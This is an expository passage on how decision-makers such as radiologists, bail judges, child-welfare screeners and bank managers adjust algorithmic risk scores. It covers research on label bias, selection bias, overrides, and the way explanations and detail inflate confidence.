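Someone who followed the rule perfectly would have b and d equal to 1, and would use the likelihood ratio given what they had already seen. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so a prediction that would triple the odds if given full weight raised them by only about a third.

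Underweighting alone can't explain the harm, because a person who adjusts an estimate too little in the right direction still improves it. In the best-fitting version of the equation, radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. They had been told in the instructions that the AI used only the image.

In an invented case, a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 60% probability, while the AI gives 30%. Because 30% is well above the usual 10%, she raises her estimate. But the AI's figure was already based on the same shadow, so she should probably have lowered it. The researchers estimate that ignoring this overlap in information pointed in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in those the AI increased the average error by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25.1%,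 ignoring the overlap led to an update in the right direction that was no larger than it should have been, and the error fell by 9.5 points. In the rest, the error rose by 3.2 points, so the average change across all assessments was close to zero.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases are best left either to the AI or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its prediction. That conclusion depends on people continuing to make these mistakes, and the experiment didn't test whether training would correct them.

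The result on patient histories needs some caution because most of these conditions have no definitive test. The researchers instead measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, who had also read the histories. If a history misled everyone in the same way, radiologists who read it would agree with the panel more often, and this would look like an improvement in accuracy. The researchers got similar results with other standards, including one based on the other participants' assessments, but those are also opinions.

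### Do people know things that the model doesn't?

Combining two estimates helps most when they are wrong in different cases. If their errors are equally large and have correlation r, their average has an error variance of (1 + r)/2 times that of either one. Averaging gains nothing when r is 1, halves the variance when r is 0, and cuts it to a quarter when r is −0.5. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that when the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, a decision-maker can combine the two estimates in a way that guarantees an improvement, even when unsure how good the information behind each one is. An analyst who works from the same reports as the model is likely to make errors that are positively correlated with the model's, because a mistake in the file, such as a wrong burglary time, affects both estimates.

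An organisation can use its own records to test whether people add anything to a model's estimates. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) presents a statistical test of whether experts' decisions still help to predict the outcome once the model's inputs are known. In terms of the odds rule, the decision is the item c, and the test checks whether its likelihood ratio differs from 1. The researchers applied the test to emergency physicians' decisions about whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, and found strong evidence that the decisions contained information that a common risk score for such patients lacked. They treat this as necessary but not sufficient for usefully combining the decisions with the score, since someone still has to find a way to use what the physicians know.

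The amount of useful information people add can be small. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much of the available information is present in people's decisions and in an AI's predictions. In a task that involved judging faces, the AI's predictions provided about 65% of the possible value and people's unaided decisions about 15%. The breakdown by feature is more useful for designing an analyst's job. For example, people made too little use of a flickering face, so drawing their attention to it would have improved their decisions more than the AI's predictions. Seeing the predictions didn't lead people to use such features, and the researchers think people simply relied on the AI. The radiologists made the opposite mistake and gave the AI too little weight, so it isn't safe to assume either error in advance.

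### Broken legs

The best argument for letting people add context is that they sometimes know a decisive fact. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. If a freshly broken leg is, say, 200 times rarer among people who go to the cinema than among people who stay at home, the odds that he will go drop from 9:1 to 9:200, and the probability drops to about 4%.

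A model can't easily learn the effect of a broken leg from data, because too few people in its records had one on the evening in question, but the observer already knows the effect. Claim 4471 from the benefits office could be a similar case. Two address changes raised its score from 5% to 30%. If the analyst discovers that the claimant never moved, and that the council had renamed the street and then corrected the spelling, the score should go back to 5%.

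But almost every case has something unusual about it. People can easily explain why their unusual fact matters, and they seldom find out what would have happened if they had ignored it. Suppose 4 of the office's 400 flagged claims have a real broken leg and are certainly sound. An analyst spots and clears all 4, along with 40 others for reasons that seem just as good but predict nothing. About 12 of those 40 contain an overpayment. If she had cleared 44 flagged claims at random, she would have let about 13 overpayments through, so her judgement prevented only about one, even though she spotted every real broken leg.

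By 1954, about 20 studies had compared clinicians with statistical formulas, and their results gave Meehl reason to worry about this. After a later correction to one study, the formula had done at least as well as the clinicians in all of them. In several, the clinicians had all the formula's data plus additional information.

A useful broken-leg fact therefore has to be rare and nearly decisive, and the analyst should be able to explain why it is decisive without looking at the score. "The claimant never moved" easily meets this standard, but "the claimant bought a van" does not, so the office would have to count past cases to see how much it matters.

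### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Counting past cases works only if the records match the outcome that matters. Conviction records for marijuana possession, for example, don't match actual use. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) call this mismatch label bias and show that, when it exists, adding accurate information can make predictions of the true outcome worse.

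Two hypothetical districts are the same size and have identical residents. In each, half the people have a 60% chance of offending each year and the other half have a 20% chance. Police arrest 80% of offenders in the first district and 20% in the second. In both districts, three-quarters of the people arrested last year belong to the group with the 60% chance, so half of those arrested will offend again this year. But 40% of those arrested in the first district will be rearrested, compared with 10% in the second.

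A model that predicts rearrest from past arrests alone gives these people a 34% risk. If it also uses the district, it gives 40% in the first district and 10% in the second. Adding the district makes the model better at predicting arrest but worse at predicting crime, because everyone's true risk of offending is 50%. The simple model is 16 percentage points too low for everyone, while the fuller one is 10 points too low in the first district and 40 in the second. The fuller model's mean squared error for offending is more than 1.5 times the simple model's.

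A person's district can even raise their estimated risk when it should lower it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain that where there are more police, people build up the same arrest record with fewer offences. Of two people with equally long records, the one from the heavily policed area has probably offended less, and may be less likely to offend in future, but is more likely to be arrested. The researchers prove that leaving out an input improves predictions of the true outcome if, among cases alike in all other inputs, it is positively related to the recorded outcome and negatively related to the true one, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with that input. If the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by random noise, more information generally helps.

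One study used 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county to test when adding the arrest location improves a risk estimate. Nobody knows who really went on to offend, so the study simulated it, giving each person log-odds of offending equal to −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2, plus an amount ρ if the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. A model without the location did better when ρ was negative, and a model with it did better when ρ was large enough. Nobody can determine ρ from the records, so the simulation shows when using location would do harm, but not whether it does.

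Their medical example has a more direct measure of the true outcome. American health systems use predicted costs to select patients for extra care, although they want to reach the patients with the greatest need. Using a synthetic copy of real patient data, the researchers trained two models to predict future costs, one on 150 variables and the other on 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients, who tend to incur lower costs than equally sick white patients. A count of diagnosed diseases is still an imperfect measure of need, because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

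These results concern what goes into a model, but an analyst who learns from the same records can make the same mistake. If she has noticed that people from a certain district keep getting rearrested, she may add the district to a file as a warning. The information is accurate and does predict arrest, but someone who knew that police patrol the district more heavily would treat it as a reason to give the person's arrest record less weight.

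## How accurate are decisions after people adjust the score?

Most field studies of adjusted scores lack outcomes for some cases, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. When a benefits official clears a flagged claim without a review, nobody finds out whether it contained an overpayment. A judge who detains a defendant can't learn whether he would have come back to court, and a bank has no repayment record for a loan it refused. In child protection, nobody visits the family when a hotline worker closes a report, though some of these families are reported again. Grimon and Mills, in *Better Together?* (2025), calculate that in California between 2014 and 2019, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

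### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a risk tool recommends releasing 1,000 defendants before trial. A judge releases 900 of them and detains the other 100 against the recommendation. Of the 900, 90 miss a hearing or commit a new offence, which is 10%. The accuracy of her 100 overrides depends on what those defendants would have done if released, which the court's records can't show. If 60 of them would have missed a hearing or offended, she was very good at identifying high-risk defendants. If only 5 would have, the defendants she detained were lower-risk on average than those she released.

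A tempting shortcut is to assume that the detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores. But this amounts to assuming that the judge knew nothing useful beyond the score, which is what the study is supposed to find out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, write the resulting error as

selection bias = misconduct rate of everyone up to a given score − misconduct rate of those among them whom judges released

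where the first rate includes what the detained people would have done. The error is zero only if the judges' choices within that group have nothing to do with how the defendants would behave.

A judge's strictness also distorts the comparison. A judge who releases half of all defendants will probably see less misconduct than one who releases 90%, even if she is worse at predicting which defendants will commit it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 85% of defendants, they estimate how much misconduct there would be if the court released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

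To estimate what the misconduct rate would be if every defendant were released, the researchers use the fact that the court's rota assigns judges to cases more or less at random. Judges on comparable shifts see similar defendants, so they differ mainly in whom they release. In an invented example, one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants and sees a misconduct rate of 12%, while another releases 90% and sees 13%. A straight line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%. This is the estimated rate for the whole group, including the people both judges detained. The estimate is most reliable when some judges release nearly everyone, because the line then extends only slightly past the data. Without the random assignment, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

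### Bail judges and their algorithm

Angelova and colleagues applied this method to 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for factors such as age at first arrest and earlier convictions. It gives each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for a new arrest, as happened in 16% of cases. By law, the judges could consider only these two risks, so they couldn't, for example, override the algorithm to punish a defendant.

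Pretrial services officers do the analyst's job in this system. Their reports give the judge the scores along with information the algorithm doesn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges, an address and a telephone number. Officers noted an aggravating factor in about 10% of cases, usually a perceived threat to the community, and recommended overriding the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Judges generally decided from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

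The judges released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have detained, and detained 12% of those it would have released. The misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. The overall rate was about 16%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The result was much the same for missed hearings, new arrests and violent offences when each was counted alone, so the judges were probably not accepting more of one kind of misconduct to reduce another.

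The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges would have done better by releasing people at random, but this result is less certain. Out of every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, and about 13 of those missed court or faced a new arrest. The researchers estimate that releasing all 100 would have led to 14.7 such cases. The 17 detained people would therefore have added only about 1.5 cases, a rate of 9%, well below the rate among those released. But the 14.7 estimate has a standard error of one point, so the true value could easily be a point or two higher. If it were 16.7, the detained people's rate would be about 21%, and the detentions would look reasonable. The judges' 2.4-point shortfall against the algorithm is better established, with a standard error of only 0.5 points.

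### What the better judges did differently

Judges who did well tended to keep doing well, so the differences between judges were not just luck. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the first half of the period was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the second half. Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm from the rest. On average, the first group's misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's, and the other judges' rate was 1.5 points below it.

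The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, at similar scores and for defendants with similar algorithm inputs. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no measurable difference to whether a judge was in the stronger group. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group, but this was the only clear result among eight characteristics. If none of the eight mattered, chance would still produce at least one such result about a third of the time.

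The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges were more reluctant than stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more willing to release people with aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. The researchers give no figures for either claim about prediction. So in this court, the officers sometimes added useful context, and many judges gave it too little weight.

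Even so, misjudging the report explains little of the damage. The researchers built a model that predicted the weaker judges' decisions from everything coded in the reports. If these judges had always followed their habits as the model described them, their misconduct rate would have been about one percentage point above the algorithm's. The other 2.5 points came from decisions that departed from those habits, whatever the reason.

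One known cause was a judge's recent experience with a different defendant. After handling the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, weaker judges released fewer unrelated defendants. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the stronger judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. These are self-reports, but they fit the court's data, in which stronger judges more often ordered drug or alcohol treatment and less often required money.

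### Call workers who saw the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers observe how people respond to incorrect risk scores. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to send a report for investigation, which they call screening it in. In August 2016, the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risks that the child would enter foster care or be the subject of another report. If the foster care score was 18 or more, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the report.

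After the launch, the county found that the software had been fetching some inputs wrongly, often entering a zero where the records contained something else. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers had seen with the scores they should have seen. The data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those the law required the county to investigate. Most of the errors were small.

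The workers' decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They did less well when the displayed score was too high. They screened in 57% of reports wrongly shown as needing a supervisor's approval to close, compared with 66% of all reports with that label.

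Visits to the families support the hotline workers' choices. Among investigated families in the same band of displayed scores, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. This comparison covers only families that hotline workers chose to investigate, so we can't tell from it how many of the closed reports also needed attention.

The workers could make these corrections because they had heard the call and could open the administrative records that the software was misreading. If a history of earlier reports reached the model as a zero, workers could still see it in the records. Relying on these records was not double counting, because the model had not really used them.

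Workers could have produced this pattern without noticing that a score was wrong, because reading the file and paying little attention to the displayed score would also have brought their decisions closer to the correct score. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that workers did use the tool, because they screened in 71% of the highest-risk reports after the launch, up from 58% before. But among those same reports, the displayed score made almost no difference, even when it was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score really had so little influence, something else about the launch, such as closer attention to the records, may have caused much of the rise.

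The workers had also made these decisions for years without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced. This may be an advantage when the scores are right, but an office full of newer workers may be less likely to catch a faulty input.

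### Explaining away a score

In Douglas County, Colorado, caseworkers discussed each report and reached a view before they looked at the score. In transcripts covering 207 reports, Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both times towards taking the concerns further. One caseworker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number". The tool also displayed the percentage of children at each score who later entered foster care, but the caseworkers never used these percentages in their discussions.

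When the score contradicted their view, caseworkers looked for reasons why it was wrong. Some of these reasons were sound. The model used 460 items of historical data but nothing from the new report, so it couldn't take into account an injury a child had just suffered. Caseworkers also knew when a family was already receiving help, in which case a high risk might not call for another investigation. They could then close the report while still agreeing with the score, because the model predicted removal from home within two years, while they had to decide whether to investigate now.

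Other reasons were guesses. Caseworkers attributed high scores to parents' criminal records, which they could see on their screens but the model didn't use. Some admitted they hadn't read the training material. The researchers never saw caseworkers question a score that agreed with their decision.

Eiermann and colleagues found no association between the scores and the decisions, but their sample is small. The margin of error is wide enough that a score of 20 could triple the odds of an investigation compared with a score of 1. The transcripts also don't cover what happened to the children later, so they show how caseworkers defended their decisions but not whether those decisions were right.

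### Trials that withhold the score

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by giving officials the score in randomly chosen cases and then following every family, including those nobody investigates. Grimon and Mills designed their trial this way, with 4,681 reports. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, used a similar design in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records for some of 4,752 child referrals. When supervisors had the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care, little changed for the others, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment.

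This is good evidence that supervisors with a score did better than supervisors without one. It doesn't show that departing from the score improved their decisions, because the trial had no group in which the county simply followed the algorithm. The bail study compared judges' decisions with those the algorithm would have produced, but didn't test how judges would have done without a score. The results are compatible, because a person may make better decisions with a score than without one and still do worse than if they had simply followed it.

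A change in decisions doesn't by itself show that accuracy improved. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) found that in 121 American counties, investigators confirmed about 1% fewer cases of maltreatment after their agencies adopted risk tools. This could mean fewer false alarms or more missed harm.

The effect of overrides on racial disparities also varies. Summarising earlier research on bail in Kentucky, De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in detention. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the share of reports that workers screened in fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the county introduced the tool. Angelova and colleagues estimate that about a third of the judges they studied treated white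 and non-white defendants of equal risk more evenly than the algorithm did. These judges also tended to be the more accurate ones.

### Why adjustment helped in one place and hurt in another

The call workers look much better than the judges partly because they faced an easier test. They only had to beat a faulty score, and the researchers measured their success largely by how closely they followed the corrected one. The judges had to predict defendants' behavior more accurately than a working score did. If the county had run the corrected score alone and followed up every family, the call workers might also have proved less accurate than the score.

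The two groups also had different things to correct. A worker who sees three earlier reports in a file can tell, without any skill at forecasting, that a score based on none is too low. The judges' information included the algorithm's inputs, which were presumably correct in most cases, so they could improve on the algorithm only by knowing how much an unusual charge or a missing telephone number should change a prediction. That is hard to know without counting past cases, as the example of the benefits office and the van showed.

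The judges had little chance to learn from experience, because a released defendant who was arrested again generally appeared before a different judge. Nobody had to approve their overrides either, whereas in Allegheny County a worker needed a supervisor's agreement to close a report with one of the highest scores. Either difference could matter, but the studies can't separate their effects, because nobody has varied one feature while keeping the others the same.

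Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode recommendations hired worse employees. When doctors departed from a guideline for treating an irregular heartbeat, usually no measurable difference in how patients respond to treatment justified the departure. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, possibly because they know when an exception makes sense. The results for bail judges are similarly mixed, since most did harm when they made exceptions but a few did not.

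### Adjustments that a model can copy

At a large American bank, managers routinely changed the ratings that a statistical scorecard gave to business borrowers. *Managers Versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) studied 37,449 ratings of 4,414 firms between 2010 and 2018. The scorecard rated each firm from 1 (low risk) to 15. A manager then set the final rating after reviewing the scorecard's rating and other information, including views on how well the firm was run. Managers raised ratings more often than they lowered them, in some cases from 7 to 13, and made most of their changes to ratings in the middle of the scale.

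Fairly simple machine learning programs reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. They relied mainly on financial figures and gave less weight to the quality of a firm's management. The programs could use the scorecard's rating as an input, so they matched some final ratings by predicting that the manager would not change that rating. Each firm also appears eight or nine times on average, which may have made its next rating easier to predict.

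The result still suggests that most of the managers' judgement followed patterns in data that the bank already had. The bank could therefore have tested those patterns against past loans and put the useful ones into the scorecard. Any information that only a manager had, such as a remark by a borrower's finance director, would be in the small part that the programs couldn't predict, along with the managers' inconsistencies. Some of the variation depended on which manager handled the loan.

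Harding and Vasconcelos don't test whether the managers' changes were right. The data contain only 359 defaults, and lenders often renegotiate a troubled loan before it fails. The program's 95% accuracy measures only how well it predicts the managers' decisions, and a program that predicted them perfectly would also repeat their mistakes.

### When the tool absorbs the overrides

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) seems to have built its officers' disagreements into its risk tool without such a test. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reports that the agency has used an automated system since 2012 to recommend which migrants to detain or release. Officers who disagree can record a dissent. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019), a working paper covering 2012 to 2016, defines a punitive bias as a greater tendency to dissent from low risk ratings than from high ones.

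In the published version of the study, Koulish and Calvo found that when this gap was larger, later versions of the tool had harsher scoring rules. They conclude that the agency changed the tool to accommodate its officers and supervisors. Officers and the people who edited the rules may instead have been responding to the same political pressure, which the study also found to affect dissent. In either case, changing the rules to match dissents makes the tool more accurate only if the dissents were right.

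Changing a tool to match officers' decisions can hide mistakes, as a hypothetical case shows. A tool recommends releasing 1,000 people who each have one old minor conviction, but officers detain 400 of them. Of the 600 they release, 30 (5%) fail to appear at a later hearing. The agency concludes from the 400 overrides that the tool underrates old convictions, and adds points until the tool recommends detention for everyone in this group. Officers now agree with the tool nearly every time, up from 60%, but the agency has learned nothing new about who fails to appear. Because it now releases almost nobody in this group, it also no longer collects the data that showed 95% of those released returning to court.

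The tool could originally recommend detention without bond, detention with the possibility of bond, release, or referral to a supervisor (The Intercept, 2020). In 2017, ICE went further and removed the recommendation to release. Above the Law's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool To Make Sure It Can Always Keep* (2018) cites a Reuters report in which an agency spokesman confirmed the change and said staff could still override the tool. An officer who wanted to release a low-risk person therefore had to act against the tool's recommendation or without its support.

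The missing recommendation probably mattered, even though officers could still release people. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences judges face for their decisions, for example by making a judge who followed the tool easier to defend if something goes wrong.

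People can also override a model by changing its inputs, which is harder to see. Before the scorecard calculated a rating, managers at the bank could change a firm's balance sheet figures, for instance by substituting their own valuation of its property. Harding and Vasconcelos had no record of these changes. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes research in which some child welfare workers manipulated the risk assessment, while others escalated cases they would not have judged risky themselves.

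*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared scores from a risk assessment used in more than 30 American states with the same caseworkers' notes, and found that the scores did not match the family's risk as described in the notes. Developers have since reused that assessment in more complex algorithms. A model trained on such forms uses answers that the caseworkers may not have believed.

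## How does a stated cause change what a decision-maker believes?

The benefits official receives claim 4471 with a score of 30% and a note from the analyst, "Probably undeclared income from removals work." He could read the note as the reason the model gave a high score, as the cause of the overpayment, or as the analyst's guess about this claimant. Each reading needs different evidence and calls for a different action.

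### One line, three readings

| How the official reads the line | Evidence that would support it | What he should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is what raised the score | The score falls when someone changes that input and reruns the model | Check that the input is correct |
| It is what produces overpayments | Otherwise similar claims have fewer overpayments when the cause is absent | Remove the cause |
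| It is the analyst's guess about this claim | Records that show what this claimant earned | Test the guess before relying on it |

For claim 4471, only the last reading is right. The claimant's two house moves raised the score, which suggests two steps, neither involving a van. The office could check the model's input by confirming the moves. If moving causes overpayments, perhaps because people forget to report a lower rent, the office could also send a reminder to everyone who moves.

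Suppose the official takes the line as the reason for the score. He then wrongly believes the model detected a business and counts the 30% as support for the analyst's story. He asks the claimant for her accounts. She shows him that the removals firm belongs to someone else with the same name, and he closes the claim without looking at her rent. If undeclared work causes one in ten overpayments among claims with this score, ruling it out lowers the risk only from 30% to about 28%, which is still nine times the risk for the average claim.

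The Dutch police managers who wanted reasons for crime predictions got notes such as "outdated locks", which fit all three readings equally well.

### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Writing down a cause can change an analyst's own beliefs before anyone else reads it. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) report from earlier research that naming a possible outcome makes people think it is more likely, and that the effect is particularly strong when they have to imagine or explain the outcome first.

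Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz first showed in 1977 that explaining a possible event can make people think it more likely. Their task was much like an analyst's. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe how participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and then wrote down why a patient might later have done a particular thing, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Those who had explained an event thought the patient more likely to do it, even though they knew it was hypothetical. Other researchers found the same effect with elections, sports results and people's own performance on word puzzles, and in one experiment the extra confidence was still there a week later.

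Psychologists have disagreed about why explaining an event makes it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, argued that an event may seem more likely simply because it has become easier to imagine, even if no one has thought of a cause. Koehler's review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), proposes that people who explain something temporarily assume it is true and then ask how well it accounts for the evidence. Meanwhile, they neglect the alternatives and look for and weigh evidence differently. On this account, any task that requires someone to treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. Filling in a box on a form for "cause of the high risk" would be such a task, because the analyst has to assume that the risk is high.

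### When the evidence turns out to be false

People can also keep believing an explanation after the evidence for it has been discredited. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) told students that they had done well or badly at a task, then told them that the experimenters had fixed the result in advance. The students' opinions of their own ability still reflected the false result.

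Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether writing an explanation makes this worse. Stanford students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, and saw each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. For half the students, the successful firefighter was the risk-taker, and for the other half he was the cautious one. Some students then wrote an explanation of the pattern. The experimenters told most of the students that both cases were fictitious and that other students had received the opposite pattern. In the first of the two experiments, they also said that they did not know the true relationship between risk-taking and success.

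Afterwards the students estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on new questions. The table shows the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate for bad ones in the second experiment, in percentage points.

| What the students did | Cases favoured risk-taking | Cases favoured caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the cases, never learned that they were fictitious | +42.1 | −38.5 |
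| Read the cases, then learned that they were fictitious | +26.1 | −9.9 |
| Read the cases, wrote an explanation, then learned that they were fictitious | +37.1 | −30.5 |

If the correction had worked completely, the two columns would be the same. They still differed by 36 points among students who hadn't written an explanation and by 68 points among those who had. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because each cell had only ten students. The combined result was clear, although on one of the experiment's three measures the effect of explaining was too small to distinguish from chance.

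When the experimenters questioned them, the students described the correction accurately and nobody suspected a further trick, but they still felt that the relationship they had explained was the correct one. Anderson and colleagues concede that this isn't always unreasonable, since false data can lead a person to think of a real mechanism. But students who saw opposite cases became about equally sure of opposite theories, which can't both be true.

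An analyst is in the same position as these students if she has worked out that claimant 4471 moved twice because the claimant's removals business was growing. If she then learns that the web page belongs to someone else, she may delete it from the file and still think the claimant probably has some kind of undeclared work.

### Readers believe a claim more when someone explains it

The official only reads the explanation. In *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, Tešić and Hahn (2023) ran five experiments on how explanations affect readers. In the first, 130 people rated their confidence in several claims, such as that the Black Death ended mostly because of quarantines. Half of them also read a short explanation of how this would have worked: people stayed away from the infected, left home only when necessary and, if they could afford it, escaped to the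 country. Average confidence in the claims was 58.9% without an explanation and 70.0% with one. The explanation of the Black Death claim contained no data on whether quarantine had ended the plague.

In later experiments, a named person made the claim in a conversation, and readers who got an explanation also rated that person as a more reliable source. In the second experiment, their average rating was 58%, compared with 45% among readers who got no explanation. The largest experiment, with 959 people, varied who was speaking. An explanation raised confidence from 49% to about 60% when the speaker was a layperson, such as a high school student, and from about 65% to 70% when the speaker was an expert.

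It can be sensible to trust someone more because they give a reason. People who know a subject can usually say more about it, so giving a reason is evidence of knowledge, and the odds rule from the earlier section can be used to work out how much it should count. Suppose analysts at the benefits office may leave the cause blank, and they fill it in for 90% of the flagged claims that turn out to be overpaid and for 45% of the sound ones. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the presence of a cause should raise the official's estimate that a claim is overpaid from 30% to 46% before he reads what it says. If the office then makes the cause compulsory, analysts fill it in for every claim, the ratio drops to 1, and the official has to judge the content instead. An official who is used to the old forms may still trust a flag more because it comes with a cause, and so may one who reads explanations from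 an AI system that can produce a paragraph for any prediction.

### A more detailed story is a less probable one

Detail makes a cause more convincing, but every added detail is another thing that could be wrong. The probability that two things are both true is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B if A is true. Because that can't be more than 1, the combination can't be more probable than A alone. For the benefits office, the probability that a claim like 4471 contains an overpayment is 30%. If undeclared work accounts for one in ten of these overpayments, the probability of an overpayment that comes from undeclared work is 3%, and the probability that the work is removals is lower still.

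In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, which is known as the conjunction effect. Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is outspoken and was deeply concerned with social justice as a student. Most people thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The more detailed version fit Linda's description better, and people seem to have judged the fit instead of the probability. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people made this kind of mistake less often when asked how many out of 100 people belonged to each group.

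The CAS developer's example of drug users and bad locks has the same structure. The marked square in the earlier calculation had a 17% probability of burglary. If drug users commit half the burglaries there, and half of those are through doors with bad locks, then the probability of a burglary by a drug user through a door with a bad lock is about 4%. A manager may well find this detailed account more believable than the 17% figure alone, and send someone to talk about locks.

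This applies to details that the analyst has guessed. If she has confirmed that the claimant runs an undeclared business, she has added evidence, and the estimated risk should rise in line with the likelihood ratio. In the file, a guess and a confirmed finding can differ only by a word like "probably".

### More information, more confidence

Two older studies show that people can grow more confident as they learn more about a case without becoming more accurate. In 1965, Stuart Oskamp gave psychologists and students a patient's life story in stages and asked them the same questions about him after each stage. Their confidence rose steadily, but their accuracy barely changed. Paul Slovic asked experienced horse-race handicappers to predict the results of past races from a few items of information and then from more and more. Their confidence rose with every addition, but their accuracy did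 not. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, retold Slovic's study in a book for intelligence analysts because of this result.

The handicappers chose the items themselves and started with those they thought most important, so one would expect later items to add less. Their confidence should have levelled off too, but it did not. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite experiments in which even answers that people gave with absolute certainty were wrong about 20% of the time, and people were willing to bet money on them.

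*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment similar in design to Oskamp's, but with an AI supplying the extra information. People answered difficult questions alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation of that answer. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, though the explanation made them more confident. They would have done better by always copying the AI, which had been right about 76% of the time in the past, as they had been told.

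People also overestimate how well an explanation helps them understand the model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. An official who reads a computed or machine-written reason for a score may similarly feel sure that he knows how the model works.

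### Longer and more fluent explanations from AI systems

Language models can now write the stated cause, so researchers have tested how the text's length and style affect readers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from three models, with explanations of different lengths, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. For one model, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. The shortest kind had about 9 words and gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence.

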